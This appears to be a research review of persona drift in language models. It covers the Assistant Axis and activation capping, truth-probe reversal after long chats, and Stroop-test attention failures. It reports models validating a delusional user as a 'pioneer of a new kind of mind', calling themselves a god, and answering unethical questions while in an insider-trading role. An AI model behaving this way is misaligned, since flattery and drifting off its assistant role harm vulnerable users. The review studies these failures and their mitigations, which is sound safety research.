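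A second measurement applies the earlier test of instruction salience to activations. It takes the projection after the same conversation with and without the instruction, and measures the gap between the two. Salience measured from behaviour can fall under either main explanation, but the gap in projections may distinguish them. In the earlier Bayesian example, the log-odds of "chatty" start at −6.9 with the instruction, and each contrary turn adds 0.18. If they start at 0 without the instruction, then after 38 contrary turns they are about 0 with it and about 6.9 without it, so the gap is still 6.9. If the projection tracks log-odds, as the steering results of Bigelow and colleagues suggest, in-context learning leaves the gap unchanged and context-length degradation shrinks it.

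Xiang put two different prompts before the same human-written passage and measured how much the model's activations differed along that passage. The prompts differed by anything from one word to their whole subject. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference in activations shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt and α was between 0.55 and 0.7. At an α of 0.6, a tenfold increase in distance leaves a quarter of the difference. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to cancel dilution, the difference stopped shrinking or grew with distance.

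This is direct evidence that a prompt's imprint fades during unrelated text, but the fading may not be a failure. Untrained networks forgot more slowly, with an α of 0.2 to 0.5, so training seems to teach models to forget old text faster, which is sensible when a passage has changed subject. The fading rate in trained models also depended on the passage, which simple dilution doesn't predict. Most of these prompts were ordinary sentences, with no instruction that the model still had to follow.

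### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from the others it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester or ghost, a model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest.

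In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from assistant-like ones, such as evaluator, to fantastical or theatrical ones, such as bard. The default assistant lay almost at the assistant-like end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for the roles that the model fully adopted. Steering the models along this axis changed their behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the lab that developed it. After being steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

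One study of drift had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns and no system prompt for the tested models. All three tested models stayed in their usual assistant range during coding and writing help, but moved far out of it during therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Since the limit on turns was the same, the number of turns can't easily explain the difference. The conversations may have differed in token count, though coding replies are often longer. There was also no system prompt whose influence could fade. Unfamiliar content could still play a part if post-training covered coding much better than talk about a model's inner life.

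Much of this movement may not be drift in the strict sense, however, because the models were answering different messages. A numerical summary of the latest user message's meaning predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, a model may move mainly because someone has just asked it what the air tastes like, with the previous 14 turns having little effect. But messages within a therapy chat resemble one another, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. Ending every conversation with the same test message would separate the effect of the history from that of the latest message.

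In one case study, the first message cast Qwen as a broker in insider trading, which put its position far from the assistant end. Requests for a fictional backstory moved it further away, while requests for practical explanations brought it back. After enough practical requests, the model refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. If the first message were simply losing influence, the model would also return to its default, but its position wouldn't move back and forth with the kind of request.

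### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then prevented the movement with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v points towards the assistant end, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v to a reply with a projection of 3 and leaves a reply with a projection of 6 unchanged. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from the role experiment, which is close to the default assistant's average. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

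Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit them, without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. Each prompt was given on its own, so the figure doesn't measure drift. The evidence from longer chats is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. With the cap, it gave measured answers to the same messages.

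The cap shows that position on the axis affects behaviour, but not what moved the model there. Like extra attention to the system prompt, the cap could help whatever caused the drift. Position also leaves out a lot about how the model behaves. Qwen was about equally far from the assistant end when it played an angel and when it played a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Facts that reverse and facts that hold

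Lampinen and colleagues built a better control for length into their study of Gemma 3, because they asked about related and unrelated facts after the same conversation. They fitted a classifier to the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Then they computed a margin over each set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

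The score φ is higher when the classifier classifies an answer as true. A positive margin means that the activations separate true answers from false ones in the usual direction, and a negative margin means that the direction is reversed.

The researchers replayed a published conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which the assistant promotes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin became negative only for questions on the conversation's own topic, which is the reversal described earlier, and stayed roughly level for generic questions. The 27-billion-parameter model's answers changed in the same way:

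| Questions | Correct with no history | After the consciousness chat | After the chakras chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of model it is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Length can't explain why scores fell sharply for one set of answers but not the other, because both sets followed the same text. A model that had become less capable would guess, and guessing on yes-or-no questions gives a score of about 50%. A score of zero means that the model consistently gave the answers the conversation suggested.

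In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Context-length degradation would have moved them in only one direction, because the context only gets longer. After the conversation about chakras, a single exchange in which the assistant criticised its own earlier replies reversed much of the change, though the margin stayed below zero.

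Stories had much less effect. Gemma's representations hardly changed when the user asked for science fiction and the assistant wrote about a civilisation inside the sun, so the model doesn't adapt them to everything in its context. Lampinen and colleagues think it adapts them to the role it is playing, which is a form of in-context learning. But they studied only a few conversations and chose dramatic ones, so ordinary conversations, such as one about shopping for furniture, may have far less effect.

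### Attention that cannot tighten its focus

A mechanistic case for degradation comes from a test psychologists have used since the 1930s. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave models images of colour words in coloured ink and asked for the ink colours. When the word "red" appears in blue, a person has to suppress the habit of reading in order to name the colour. Models have the same problem because they have had far more practice reading words than naming colours.

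*AI fails classic attention test* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of 5 mismatched words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 24% correctly in lists of 40. People stay accurate on long lists.

The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, attributes the result to a failure to strengthen control as interference rises. In Dolan's *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (2026), Patel describes attention as a soft constraint that can give a competing response less weight but can't exclude it. In a long chat, the system prompt would correspond to the task and the conversation to the distracting words. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites the study as a reason personas fade, though its own experiments did not measure attention.

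Models named the colours of meaningless strings of X's almost perfectly, so the collapse required a conflict between word and colour, not just length. That supports interference rather than dilution. The results still have weaknesses as evidence about drift. Self-conditioning could also contribute to the collapse, because a model that has read out a few words instead of naming their colours has examples of the wrong task in its own answer. Supplying the correct colours for the first 39 words and testing only the 40th would show how much self-conditioning contributes. GPT-4o and Claude are also closed models, so the researchers had to infer the mechanism from the answers.

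Newer models did only slightly better. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025 found similar failures, although GPT-5 made no errors when it wrote code to do the task. Larger models seem to do better on a text version of the test. In *CogBattery* (2026), models gave the distracting word 33 percentage points more often than people did, but the gap was only 9 points for models with at least 27 billion parameters. Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, which suggests the weakness may be partly due to distribution shift.

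Some work on attention supports the general idea. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, traced distraction to a group of attention heads that gave relevant text too little attention, and reduced the distraction by increasing that attention. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the model writes down which section of a long text it needs, and software hides the other sections. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B lost only about 1 to 2 points of accuracy this way, so these models can often identify which text matters even if their attention can't block the rest.

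### When a direction changes its meaning

Every measurement along a fixed direction assumes that the direction represents the same thing at turn 80 as at turn 1. Lampinen and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They fitted their first classifier without conversation history, then tested it after a user had declared "opposite day" and two sample questions had been given reversed answers. The classifier now labelled true answers false and false answers true. It had probably been detecting the expected answer, which is normally the true one. They added opposite-day examples to the training data to correct this, but the new direction still reversed in the chats about consciousness and chakras. This could mean that the model changed what it represents as true, or that the direction no longer represented truth.

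Steering can fail for the same reason. With no conversation history, a push along one direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras chat, the same push made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness chat it worked as intended. A cap on the Assistant Axis could also misfire late in some conversations, although it worked in those that Lu and colleagues replayed. Other axes are possible too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only for measurement.

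An activation can also change along with behaviour without causing it. Lampinen and colleagues measured activations after the "Yes" or "No" was already in the text, so those activations can't have produced the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, makes the same point about attention patterns and calls for intervention instead.

In the furniture shop case, an experimenter could continue the banter to turn 80, then reset the projection to its turn-2 value just before the probe. If the share of probes that drew opinions fell from 61% to near 2%, movement along that direction would account for most of the drift. Repeating the test after 80 turns about delivery times would show whether length moves the model along the same direction.

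Researchers outside the leading companies can run such tests only on open models. The largest model in these studies of model internals was Llama 3.3 70B, and none of the three models that Lu and colleagues used had been trained for reasoning. The results may not carry over to the leading models, since the reversal varied with model size even within the Gemma 3 family.
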